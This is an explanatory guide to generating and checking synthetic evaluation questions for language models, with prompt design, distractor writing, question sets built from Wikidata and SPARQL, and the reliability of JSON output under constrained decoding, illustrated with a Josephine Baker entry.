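Questions made from templates need no model, which makes them a useful baseline for judging the other questions. But their style is easy to recognise, so Khudov had Gemini Pro reword some of them.

Writing questions from single facts makes it easy to see where an answer came from, but most of the questions test recall, because one fact rarely supports anything else. Splitting sentences into facts can also separate a claim from its qualification. If a program split the Baker entry's sentence about Eddie Carson in the wrong place, the resulting fact would be well sourced but might be false. Topics are a better starting point for an encyclopedia entry full of doubts and exceptions, while single facts suit registers and tables, where each line already makes sense on its own.

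### How much does the wording of the prompt matter?

The wording of the prompt matters a lot, and it is hard to predict what will work. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) recorded what happened as they refined their prompts for two existing tests based on Wikipedia passages.

CondaQA tests whether a model understands what follows from a negative statement. For a passage about adult manatees having no canine teeth, a suitable question is "If someone discovered a canine tooth, could it belong to an adult manatee?" DROP tests counting and arithmetic, for example with a question about how many touchdowns a player scored in a game when the report mentions them one at a time.

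The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model available when they began. For each version of the prompt, one of them read 16 questions and counted how many met the original guidelines. They then tested the best version on a larger sample.

| Version | CondaQA | Valid | DROP | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions for human annotators, full task | 3 of 16 | Instructions for human annotators | 10 of 16 |
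| 2 | Instructions for human annotators, questions only | 4 of 16 | New prompt | 4 of 16 |
| 3 | New prompt | 6 of 16 | Write eight, filter out simple questions | 5 of 16 |
| 4 | Write eight, apply three filters | 11 of 16 | Add filters for double questions and unsuitable answers | 7 of 16 |
| 5 | Add a filter for questions that repeat the negative statement | 13 of 16 | List nine types of question | 12 of 16 |
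| 6 | List types of reasoning | 6 of 16 | Add a filter for outside knowledge | 16 of 16 |
| Final | Version 5 | 83 of 114 | Version 6 | 102 of 115 |

Gill and colleagues conclude that guidelines for human annotators make poor prompts. That is true of CondaQA, but on DROP the guidelines did better than the first new prompt, and the researchers' prompts didn't beat them until the fifth version.

Filtering helped on both tests. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed every filter. Each filter was a separate model call that checked one narrow point, such as whether the question needed outside knowledge. Four filters could add up to 32 calls per passage, which is still far cheaper than paying a person to write the question.

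From the first new prompt to the final sample, validity rose from 37.5% to 72.8% on CondaQA and from 25% to 88.7% on DROP. Filtering accounts for nearly all of the gain on CondaQA. On DROP, the biggest single improvement came from listing nine types of question, such as subtraction, comparison and counting, and having the model write one of each and rank them. When the researchers tried a similar list on CondaQA, with types such as cause and effect or social norms, the number of valid questions fell from 13 to 6, so a prompting method that works on one dataset may not work on another.

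The results also show that 16 questions are too few to judge a prompt reliably. The increase from 4 valid questions to 5 on DROP could easily be chance. All 16 questions from the final DROP prompt were valid, but the rate fell to 88.7% on 115 new questions. (The paper's text gives the sample as 100, but its table gives 115, and 88.7% isn't possible with 100.) If the true rate is 88.7%, about one in seven samples of 16 will contain no invalid questions. Picking the best of several prompts makes a lucky result even more likely, so the final figure should always come from passages that weren't used to choose the prompt.

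Gill and colleagues also had the model edit passages and questions so that the answers changed, and had the same trouble with small samples. One prompt, which added a step to a DROP question, produced valid edits in 13 of 16 cases at first but only 65 of 100 in a larger sample. Another prompt, for changing which part of a sentence a negative word applied to, improved slowly over ten versions. Using the annotators' full instructions as the prompt produced no valid edits. It helped to have the model first write a question whose answer was the thing being denied, and then edit the sentence to change that answer. With filtering added, 89% of 114 edits were valid.

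All these figures depend on who does the checking. When other language researchers judged a sample of the CondaQA questions, they accepted 65%, while the author who had done the earlier checks accepted 77% of the same sample. The figures also come from a model released in April 2024. Newer models would probably score higher to begin with, but they would still need testing on new passages. Valid questions aren't necessarily difficult, and Gill and colleagues suspect that breaking the task into small steps may have made their questions easier.

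### Writing the wrong options

A multiple-choice item also needs distractors that are tempting to someone who doesn't know the answer but definitely wrong. Meeting one requirement can make it harder to meet the other.

A distractor should be the same kind of thing as the answer, so that it is tempting. Khudov tells the generators to use things from the same category that people could confuse, and checks for mismatches such as a white wine among reds. In distractor mining, a program first picks three things that resemble the answer, and the model then writes a question to which they are the wrong answers.

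Here is how this might work for Baker:

- Question: In which revue did Josephine Baker first wear the banana skirt?
- Options: (A) *La Revue nègre*, (B) *La Folie du jour*, (C) *Un vent de folie*, (D) *The Chocolate Dandies*
- Answer key: B

Baker appeared in all four shows, so knowing that she was in a show doesn't identify the answer. *Un vent de folie* is the best distractor, because anyone who read only the opening of the entry would probably choose it. If the options were *La Folie du jour*, *Hamlet*, *Swan Lake* and *Cats*, a model could find the answer without knowing anything about the skirt.

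Option C is wrong only because of the word "first". Without it, the item might have two right answers. The source passage often isn't enough to tell whether a second answer is also right, because a sentence that says where Baker danced doesn't list all the places where she didn't. Khudov checks for one version of this problem, in which a question asks for the region of a grape that grows all over the world. He also reviewed 97 questions that every tested model got wrong, and removed 54 of them for faults such as a wrong answer key, duplicate options or options that were all correct.

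The easiest way to keep a multiple-choice question from having two right answers is to ask about a fact that has only one value. A person has one birthplace and one date of death, so any other city or date is wrong. The options must also be equally specific, or "St. Louis" and "Missouri" will both be right for someone born in St. Louis.

Dates and numbers need a little more care as answer options. Majurski and Matuszek give an example question about the year the French navy defended the fortress of Louisbourg, with the options 1755, 1756, 1757 and 1758. The answer is 1757. The passage mentions 1756 for a different French victory, and the British captured the fortress in 1758, so someone with partial knowledge might choose either. The year 1755 is only a nearby number.

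Another question asks for the date of Super Bowl 50, with the options 7 January, 7 February, 14 January and 14 February 2016. Each day and each month appears twice, so a model can't work out the answer from the options alone. If the generator had instead made each wrong option by changing one part of the correct answer, 7 February, the wrong options might have been 7 January, 14 February and 7 March. A model could then guess the answer by combining the most common day with the most common month.

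### A prompt for the Josephine Baker entry

The prompt below combines these lessons. The words in curly brackets stand for text that a program fills in.

```
Write test questions from one passage of an encyclopedia entry.

Entry: Josephine Baker, American-born French dancer and singer
Full entry, for background: {entry}
Passage to ask about: {chunk}

 1. List up to five different facts in the passage that are worth
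    asking about. Ignore references, links and captions. If nothing
    is left, return an empty list.
 2. Drop any fact that the entry presents as a claim, a rumour or
    a matter of dispute.
 3. For each remaining fact, copy the words that state it.
 4. Write a question whose answer is one name, place, date or number.
 5. Take the answer from the copied words, not from your own
    knowledge. Drop the question if the rest of the entry
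    contradicts the answer.
 6. Name people and works in full. Do not write "she", "the revue"
    or "according to the text".
 7. Add a detail only if the question would otherwise have more
    than one answer.
 8. Do not use any part of the answer in the question.
 9. Do not copy more than five words in a row from the passage.
10. List six wrong options of the same kind as the answer. For each,
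    say what rules it out. Keep the three most tempting ones that
    you can definitely rule out.

Return a JSON list. For each item give the evidence, the reasoning,
the question, the answer and the wrong options, in that order.
```

Each rule is there because of a fault that builders have run into or that the Baker entry invites:

| Rule | Fault it guards against | Example or source |
|---|---|---|
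| 1 | Repeated questions, and questions about publishers or page numbers | The topic lists of Majurski and Matuszek |
| 2 | Disputed claims that become answer keys | Eddie Carson as Baker's father |
| 3 | Answers that the passage doesn't support | The quotations that Shashidhar and colleagues require |
| 4 | Questions that need a description as an answer | Zhang, Liu and colleagues |
| 5 | Facts added from training, and keys that are wrong | The 16 bananas, and *Un vent de folie* |
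| 6 | Questions that make no sense without the passage | "How old was she at the time?" |
| 7 | Ambiguous questions, and long ones that give too much help | "In which year did Josephine Baker marry?" |
| 8 | Questions that contain their answer | William Baker |
| 9 | Questions that a model can answer by recognising the wording | The same limit in Khudov's prompt |
| 10 | Distractors that are also right, or that nobody would choose | The revue question without "first" |

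Rule 8 also excludes a few good questions. For example, the generator can't write a question about Josephine Baker to which William Baker is the answer, because her name contains his surname. But applying the rule to every case is simpler than deciding each one separately.

The prompt includes the whole entry instead of YourBench's summary because a summary of three to five sentences could easily leave out the date when Baker first wore the banana skirt. Without that date, the generator could not notice that the opening paragraphs are misleading. An encyclopedia entry is short enough for current models to read in full. The chunk is still useful because it spreads the questions over the entry.

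A model won't always follow ten rules at once, so the most important ones are worth checking with separate filters, as Gill and colleagues did. For rule 6, a second call can give the model the question without the passage and ask whether it is clear who and what the question is about. For rule 10, a call can give the model the entry, the question and one distractor at a time, and ask whether that distractor could also be correct. If the generator writes eight candidates for each passage, at least one should usually pass.

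## How are questions built from a knowledge graph and checked by query?

When a question is built from a knowledge graph, a program can look up the answer using SPARQL, a query language for triples. The builder can save the query with the question and run it again years later. When a model writes a question from an article, only a reader or another model can confirm the answer key.

### The template method

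Before language models could write usable questions, researchers filled in fixed sentence patterns. For LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of 30,226 questions from 2019, a program put the names of a thing and a relation into a template and their identifiers into a matching query. Labate, de Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic dataset generation and validation with LLMs for text2sparql in Wikidata graphs*, give this example:

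| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Filled-in template | `What is <albedo> of <Saturn> ?` |
| Crowdworker's rewording | What is the total solar radiation reflected off of Saturn? |
| Query | `select distinct ?answer where { wd:Q193 wdt:P4501 ?answer }` |

Q193 is Saturn and P4501 is albedo, the share of incoming light that a body reflects. A word that starts with a question mark is a variable, so the query finds every value that completes the triple "Saturn, albedo, ...".

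LC-QuAD paid online workers to reword every question because its templates produced stilted English. The rewording was expensive, and in this case it confused a share with a total, so the answer key no longer answers the question.

Labate and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B instead of crowdworkers to reword the template questions. It turned "What is the {opera} for {based on} of {Twelfth Night}?" into "What is the name of the opera based on Twelfth Night?" Four LLM judges scored the questions from 1 to 5 for clarity, fluency and faithfulness to the template. The templates averaged 1.56, the crowdworkers' versions 3.30 and Llama's versions 4.13. One of the judges was Llama 3.1 70B, but the other three also preferred its versions.

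This is still a safe way to build a set, because the answer comes from the query and the model can only get the wording wrong. But the questions are less varied, since every question from a template has the same logical structure, and somebody has to come up with the templates.

### KGQAGen, step by step

In KGQAGen, which Zhang and colleagues built after auditing older sets, GPT-4.1 decides the structure, chooses the facts, and writes both the question and the query.

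1. Pick a seed, the thing to start from. The seeds were 16,000 subjects from Vital Articles, a list of important topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain.
2. Collect about 15 of the seed's neighbours in Wikidata, chosen at random, with the triples that connect them.
3. Ask the model whether these triples support a clear question that needs at least two hops, meaning two linked facts. If not, the model names the things worth exploring further.
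4. Add 10 to 15 random neighbours of each of those things, and repeat step 3.
5. Once the triples are sufficient, have the model write the question, the set of answers, the triples that prove them and a SPARQL query, all in one reply.
6. Run the query on Wikidata and compare the result with the model's answers.

If $G_t$ is the collection of triples after $t$ rounds and $C_t$ is the set of things that the model wants to explore, each round of expansion gives

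$$G_{t+1} = G_t \cup \text{SampledTriples}(C_t)$$

To keep the collection of triples small, the model chooses which entities to explore from the seed. A program that collected everything within two or three hops could return thousands of triples for a well-connected subject, most of them irrelevant. Starting from the Nobel Prize, for example, the model should explore the Nobel Peace Prize or Alfred Nobel and not Norway, because countries are connected to so many unrelated entities.

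From that seed, the system reached a question that asks who was born in Oberlauda, founded the International Volapük Academy and was nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize. The answer is Johann Martin Schleyer, the inventor of Volapük. The question uses three triples, but anyone who knows who founded the academy can ignore the other two. Zhang and colleagues report that 98% of their questions need two to five hops, but if many of those hops can be ignored in the same way, the figure overstates the difficulty. A stronger two-hop question leaves the middle step unnamed, so that nobody can reach the answer without working it out.

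When the answers don't match, GPT-4o mini gets up to three attempts to repair the query, and the system discards the item if they all fail. The 16,000 seeds produced 15,451 items, and the system kept 10,787 (70%). Some of the rejected questions were probably fine and only had a bad query, so the filter favours questions whose queries are easy to write.

The filter also doesn't check whether topics are balanced. Although the seeds covered a wide range of subjects, 42% of the final questions were about the arts and 17% about astronomy, so it helps to recount the topics at the end.

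### A two-hop question about Josephine Baker

Baker's entry says that she starred in the silent film *Siren of the Tropics* (1927), which Mario Nalpas and Henri Étiévant directed. Those facts make a proper two-hop question:

- Question: Who directed the 1927 film in which Josephine Baker starred?
- Answer key: Mario Nalpas and Henri Étiévant
- Supporting triples: *Siren of the Tropics*, cast member, Josephine Baker; *Siren of the Tropics*, director, Mario Nalpas; *Siren of the Tropics*, director, Henri Étiévant

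The question doesn't name the film, so a model has to identify it first. The query follows the same route, using Baker's Wikidata number, Q151972:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?director ?directorLabel WHERE {
  ?film wdt:P161 wd:Q151972 .      # Baker is in the cast of the film
  ?film wdt:P577 ?date .           # the film has a release date
  FILTER(YEAR(?date) = 1927)       # the date falls in 1927
  ?film wdt:P57 ?director .        # the film has this director
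  SERVICE wikibase:label { bd:serviceParam wikibase:language "en". }
}
```

The `SERVICE` line fetches English names, without which the result would be a list of Q numbers.

The strictness of the comparison matters here because the question has two answers. Let $A$ be the generator's set of answers and $\hat{A}$ the query's. Zhang and colleagues describe the test in two different ways. In their account of the method, an item passes only if $A = \hat{A}$. In their analysis of faulty items, it passes if the sets have at least one answer in common, $A \cap \hat{A} \neq \emptyset$. The two tests would treat the Baker item differently:

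| Generator's answers | Query's answers | Sets must be equal | Sets must overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nalpas, Étiévant | Nalpas, Étiévant | Pass | Pass |
| Nalpas | Nalpas, Étiévant | Fail | Pass |
| Nalpas, Étiévant | Nalpas, Étiévant, and the director of another film | Fail | Pass |
| Nalpas | Nalpas | Pass | Pass |

The case in the second row could easily happen, because the generator sees only a random sample of neighbours and might get one director without the other. Requiring equality takes no extra work and is clearly the better rule.

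Some of the faulty items suggest that KGQAGen used the weaker one. One question asks who led the Revolt of the Three Feudatories in 17th-century China and gives details about the man's son and wives. The answer is the general Wu Sangui, but the answer key also lists the Kangxi Emperor, the Qing dynasty, the Kingdom of Tungning and another leader, Zheng Jing. These look like the participants in the revolt, so the key probably came from a query that had lost most of the question's conditions.

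The repair prompt may have encouraged this. In it, the model is told that the query returned no results, asked for a version that returns some, and advised to avoid filters unless they are strictly necessary. The quickest way to get results is to remove a condition. In the Baker query, the model could drop the year, which would add the directors of all her other films. A safer repair prompt would include the answers, the supporting triples and an instruction to keep every condition in the question.

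### What the check misses

A matching query proves that the graph contains the answer. Even with the stricter test, three kinds of fault can get through.

**Errors in the graph.** Suppose Wikidata listed Nalpas as the only director. The generator and the query would then give the same single name, as in the last row of the table, and the item would pass with an incomplete key. The check can't expose the graph's mistakes because the generator and the query both rely on the same graph. Zhang and colleagues found 11 faulty items in a sample of 300 and traced two of them to Wikidata. One treated "flow measurement" as a company's product, although it is a task. The other had the key "Q9397141" because that entity had no English name in Wikidata.

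Gaps are more likely for some subjects than others. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *KGHaluBench* that Wikidata covers topics, cultures and languages unevenly, with less about subjects from outside the English-speaking world. A builder can compare the triples for a famous person like Baker with the encyclopedia entry, but an obscure subject may not have one.

In two KGQAGen examples, the query ran and returned the expected answer but didn't match the question. One question asks which artist created a work depicting the transit of Mercury, but its answer key gives the painting, *Mercury Passing Before the Sun*, instead of the artist, Giacomo Balla. The answer key for the other names a former president, Ricardo Jiménez Oreamuno, as the architect of Costa Rica's national stadium.

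The Baker item has a milder version of this problem. The question uses the word "starred", but the relation P161 covers everyone in the cast, so if Wikidata also lists Baker as a performer in another 1927 film, the query will return that film's director too. Queries can also miss dates. The prefix `wdt:` fetches a value without its dates, so a simple query for Baker's husbands doesn't show which one she married in 1937. The query also has to retrieve the start date of each marriage.

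Checking the answer's type would catch some of these errors. Adding the line `?director wdt:P31 wd:Q5` to the Baker query requires every answer to be a human, and the same line would have rejected the painting. Zhang and colleagues plan stricter type checks of this kind.

A more general check is to give a second model only the question, have it write its own query, and compare the results. The second model needs to be strong. Labate and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to turn questions into queries, and it got the right result only about half the time. If the results differ, it is better to read the item than to delete it.

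A question can have one answer in the graph but several in reality. GrailQA, one of the older sets in the audit, includes the question "What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene?" The answer key gives *Darwinius masillae*, but many fossils date from that period. If a graph contains only one Eocene specimen, a query will return only that one. This doesn't show that the answer is unique, because a fact can be true even if its triple is missing from the graph.

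This problem affects counting questions most. Baker adopted 12 children, but a query that counts her children returns only the number that editors have added to Wikidata. The generator could count the same triples and get the same wrong number. Taking the number from a triple that records it directly is safer.

### Making a graph out of text

Wikidata's triples are too sparse for many good questions. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) starts from Wikipedia sentences that have footnotes, checks that the cited pages support them, and turns each sentence into a small graph. A model lists the triples in the sentence and gives the type of each thing in them, such as person, date or event. A program rejects the graph if it covers too few of the sentence's words.

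The program then picks a node, meaning one of the things in the graph, and masks it. The masked node becomes the answer. It takes the first subject of a triple that meets these conditions:

- It is a named thing, such as a person or a film.
- It appears in every part of the fact, if the sentence makes more than one claim.
- It is a single thing, with no "and" in its name.
- Its name isn't part of another node's name.
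- It is the only subject or object that fits its relations in the graph.

A model writes the question by adding one triple at a time, and a second call smooths the wording. The builder can therefore control what the question asks and how many facts it uses, which is difficult with a prompt that just requests a hard question.

For a multi-hop question, the program joins two graphs. It can do this when the masked answer of one appears, unmasked, in the other. Here is how it could work for Baker:

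| Graph | Question on its own | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Tribe | Who called her 12 adopted children the Rainbow Tribe? | Josephine Baker |
| Film | Which 1927 silent film starred Josephine Baker? | *Siren of the Tropics* |
| Joined | Which 1927 silent film starred the woman who called her 12 adopted children the Rainbow Tribe? | *Siren of the Tropics* |

Few pairs of sentences overlap in this way. In the final set of 1,000 questions, 74% use one fact, 6% use two, and the other 20% are false-premise questions.

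The program makes the false premises by rule, and it uses similar rules to reword the correct questions so that a search for the exact words won't find the source:

| Type of node | Original | Reworded, still true | Altered, now false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Cristiano Ronaldo | C. Ronaldo | C. Smith |
| Date | 30 November 2024 | 9 months ago | 2 years ago |
| Country | Japan | The country with this flag (and a picture) | Vietnam |
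| Quantity | 1.5 | one point five | 2.8 |

The dates are counted back from 29 September 2025, so the model being tested must be told that date. One altered question asks which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of *Sinoeocrinus lui*. The only correct reply is that the question has a false premise.

Random changes can accidentally produce a valid question. If the program changed 1927 to 1935 in the Baker question, the result would be a valid question about *Princesse Tam Tam*, but the answer in the key would still be "false premise". To catch this, the builder could query Wikidata for the altered fact and drop the item if anything matched. Shortening names has a similar risk, since "J. Baker" could be many people.

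False-premise questions also need to be mixed with ordinary ones, because a model that called every question false would get full marks on a test made up only of false-premise questions. Without access to any documents, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 spotted more false premises than the other models, but Do and colleagues found that both tended to call any question false.

IRB has no query to show that an answer is unique, so a model judges uniqueness from general knowledge. Suppose a question asks who opened in *La Revue nègre* at the Théâtre des Champs-Élysées on 2 October 1925, and the expected answer is Josephine Baker. The dancer Joe Alex and others performed with her in the show, but a graph made from one sentence about Baker would not contain them, so a query on it would miss the error. General knowledge can catch this sort of error, but it is least reliable for obscure subjects.

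IRB's whole process produced 1,838 questions from 2,000 recent Wikipedia articles in 16 hours for about $18. Human reviewers accepted 94.5% of a sample, and most of the faults were badly formed questions caused by errors in the graphs.

### Setting the difficulty

A graph also lets the builder adjust difficulty easily by changing the length of the path between the starting point and the answer. *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) builds one graph for each topic from Wikipedia passages, using GPT-4o mini to extract the triples and Wikidata's types to check them. It then reuses the graph for many multiple-choice questions, which takes only about 600 tokens (word fragments) per question. A Level 1 question follows one link and a Level 3 question follows three.

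A question can follow a path in either direction. The question above goes from Baker to her film to its directors. The reverse question is "Which dancer starred in the 1927 film that Mario Nalpas and Henri Étiévant directed?" Direction affects how many answers are possible. For example, Baker was born in one city, but a question asking who was born in St. Louis has thousands of answers.

Longer paths did make the questions harder:

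| Subject | GPT-4o, Level 1 to 3 | Llama 3.2 3B, Level 1 to 3 | People, Level 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 93% to 86% | 87% to 66% | 99% to 89% |
| Biology | 96% to 87% | 86% to 66% | 97% to 92% |
| Mathematics | 95% to 86% | 84% to 79% | 97% to 89% |

The graph itself seems to have made the difference. When GPT-4o mini wrote questions from retrieved passages without a graph, the small Llama model got 99% or 100% of the Level 3 questions right. Adding a model to filter out bad questions hardly changed the scores.

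Amanlou and colleagues also measured how tempting the distractors were, using entropy. If the model gives the four options probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.39 when it considers all four options equally likely. On the history questions, the average rose from 0.013 at Level 1 to 0.049 at Level 3. The paper takes this as a sign of stronger distractors, but both numbers are tiny. A model that puts 99% probability on one option has an entropy of roughly 0.049. Llama was wrong about a third of the time at Level 3, so it was usually confident even when it was wrong, which makes accuracy the more useful measure here.

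Long paths can also lead off topic. Three links from Baker could lead through Paris to a bridge or a football club. Experts marked 42 of 100 unfiltered Level 3 history questions as off topic. The number fell to 9 with a filter that checks for relevance, grammar, distinct options, a single correct answer and support in the source.

KGHaluBench lets the difficulty of its questions vary at random and corrects for it afterwards. A program picks a random entity from Wikidata, favouring less common types so that people don't dominate, and then picks three of its relations at random. A template turns these into one request. For example, it might ask for an overview of Baker in about 200 words that includes her occupation, place of birth and children. The grader checks each fact against its triple and gives a point for each correct one, or one point in total if the model answers that it doesn't know.

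Robertson and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each question as

$$Q_d = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (Q_{avg} - EP)}}$$

$Q_{avg}$ is the average difficulty of the three relations, $EP$ is the popularity of the subject on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the result rises. Popularity combines measures such as page views, the length of the Wikipedia page and the number of links in Wikidata. A model's score is its accuracy on a test multiplied by the test's difficulty and divided by the average difficulty of all tests. For example, a model with 50% accuracy on a test of difficulty 0.6 scores 60% if the average difficulty is 0.5.

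This makes random tests easier to compare, but the weights for relations and subject types come from how models scored on earlier questions, so a relation may look difficult because its triples are often wrong. Giving every model the same questions avoids the issue and is simpler, unless the test has to be new each time.

### Running the queries again

Rerunning a saved query shows whether the answer to a question has changed. In a fixed file, the answer to the question about the president of Peru "now" would still be Ollanta Humala, but a query for the current president would return whoever holds the office on the day it runs. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues suggest rerunning all their queries from time to time.

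LC-QuAD 2.0 has lost usable questions since its release. Labate and colleagues ran its queries on a copy of Wikidata from August 2023, four years after the set came out. They removed queries that were invalid or too slow, and test questions whose queries returned nothing. This left 26,865 of the 30,226 questions, or 89%. The true loss may be larger, because a query can return a result that no longer matches the original answer key.

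So the program should compare the new answers with the old ones, and not just check that there are some:

| New result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Nothing relevant has changed | Keep the item |
| An extra answer | A new fact, or an old one that was missing | Check it, then update the key or narrow the question |
| A different answer | A change in the world, a correction or vandalism | Read the edit history before changing the key |
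| No answer | Someone deleted or merged an entry, or changed a relation | Repair the query or drop the item |
| An error or time-out | A fault in the query or a busy server | Try again, then simplify the query |

Replacing the answer keys automatically would be a mistake, because vandalism on Wikidata would then be recorded as a correct answer. It also helps to run the queries on a downloaded copy of Wikidata with a known date, as Labate and colleagues did, since the live version can change between queries.

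Each change to the answer keys creates a new version of the test. If one model was tested in January and another in June, the builder should regrade the January replies with the June keys before comparing the models. This is possible only if the builder has kept the replies, and any question whose wording has changed needs a new reply.

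## How reliable is the JSON that models return?

Generators usually return their items as JSON, whether they work from an article or from a graph. JSON stores data in named fields, such as `"answer": "St. Louis"`, and a program can read it only if every bracket, comma and quotation mark is in place. Three questions decide whether an item is usable:

- Does the reply parse? A missing bracket, or a friendly "Here is your question:" before the first one, stops a program from reading it.
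- Does it fit the schema? A reply can parse and still lack a field, or have text where the program expects a number.
- Are the values right?

A program can settle the first two almost instantly, but the third depends on the source.

### One item that passes two tests out of three

A JSON Schema is a formal description of the fields and types that a JSON object must have. This one describes a short-answer item:

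```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence":  {"type": "string", "minLength": 20},
    "question":  {"type": "string", "minLength": 10},
    "answer":    {"type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 60},
    "source_id": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["evidence", "question", "answer", "source_id"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` line lists the fields that can't be missing, and the last line forbids any others. The source identifier is Wikipedia's number for the entry, which is 255083 for Josephine Baker. Here is a reply that fits:

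```
{
  "evidence": "Josephine Baker was born Freda Josephine McDonald in St. Louis, Missouri.",
  "question": "In which city was the dancer Josephine Baker born?",
  "answer": "Missouri",
  "source_id": 151972
}
```

Missouri isn't a city, and 151972 is Baker's number in Wikidata, not Wikipedia. Both values have the right type, so the item passes a type check. It would also pass a check that the answer appears in the evidence.

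The builder can rule out the wrong number by changing that line of the schema to `{"const": 255083}`, which permits only one value. Leaving the field out of the request and having the program add it afterwards is simpler, since the program already knows which entry it sent. Nothing similar can rule out a wrong answer, because the schema would have to contain the correct one.

Longer replies can also put correct values in the wrong positions. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) measures separately whether a value appears anywhere in the JSON and whether it is in the correct position. For example, a reply listing Baker's four husbands and four wedding years could contain all eight values but put 1937 next to the wrong husband, Jo Bouillon.

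### Valid JSON with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between valid and correct replies across 21 models. The researchers work for JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth. The ranking therefore doesn't look like an advertisement, although the company benefits if people worry about this problem.

Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to return the answer as JSON. Most of the 5,324 texts were pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs from HotpotQA, an older question set. The others were 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting transcripts, all converted to text beforehand.

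GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, with 99.3% of its replies parsing and fitting the schema. But only 79.8% of the values were correct, and only 46.9% of its replies had every value right.

The true error rate is probably lower than these figures suggest, because the scoring was strict. "United States" was marked wrong if the key was "American", as was a correct list in a different order. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could. Still, a builder who checked only the format would have accepted nearly all of these replies.

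### How constrained decoding works

Builders can put the schema in the prompt and hope that the model follows it, or they can enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format:

1. The builder sends the schema along with the prompt.
2. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point. For the item above, the reply has to start with a curly bracket, and a colon has to follow each field name.
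3. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
4. The software masks the tokens that the grammar forbids, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
5. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the object is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write steps 4 and 5 as

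$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}$$

Here $P(s_t)$ is the model's own probability for the token $s_t$, $V_C$ is the set of tokens that the grammar allows at that point, and $Z_t$ is their total probability. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other.

Suppose the model has just written `"source_id": ` and these are its options:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
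|---|---|---|
| A quotation mark | 0.50 | 0 |
| 255 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 151 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| null | 0.10 | 0 |

Without the mask, the model would most likely write the number as text, and a validator would reject the reply. The mask ensures that the reply contains a number, but it also raises the chance of starting the wrong number from 10% to 25%. Some errors that a validator would have caught therefore become right answers, while others become wrong numbers that it can't catch.

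Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make the right answer less likely under certain conditions. The probability of the right answer $Y^*$ becomes

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the prompt, the format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that the schema allows the right answer. The limit of 60 characters in the Baker schema would break that last condition for a question about a very long book title. The proof also counts a correct answer in unreadable JSON as wrong.

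### Does enforcement change the values?

Singh and colleagues ran three models on the 115 meeting transcripts twice, with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider enforcing it as well:

| Model | Valid, prompt only | Valid, enforced | Values right, prompt only | Values right, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
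| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

The values hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid replies with enforcement than without. The difference was seven transcripts, so it may not mean much. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, since a reply cut off before its last bracket is invalid even if the software masked tokens correctly.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in programs that take orders. GPT-OSS 120B always returned valid JSON and was right 83.0% of the time with the schema in the prompt and 81.3% with enforcement. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B also returned only valid JSON under enforcement, but was right 2% of the time.

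Enforcing a JSON schema can make small models less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on simple problems, such as two-step sums, with the answers returned as JSON. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Wrong answers in valid JSON rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of all replies.

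Some of that loss is less serious than it looks, because the 19.7% includes right answers in JSON that no program could use. Usable right answers fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, and the main effect was to hide failures that had been visible.

Ray's second experiment is harder to explain. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned meeting requests into calendar entries. All its replies were valid with or without enforcement, but its accuracy fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Masking should barely affect replies that are already valid, so the cause may be a detail of the grammar, such as the spacing it requires, or a fault in the software. Ray also found that the accuracy of another model, SmolLM2, depended on which decoding software ran it.

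Other studies that try to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it disagree. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that asking for JSON made little difference on school maths problems, while enforcement lowered scores by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models on four formats and found that the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement by 1.6. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same across eleven open models, and found that accuracy was the same or better with enforcement. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that enforcement has a minor effect on accuracy, but Llama's result is a good reason to test a small sample with and without enforcement first.

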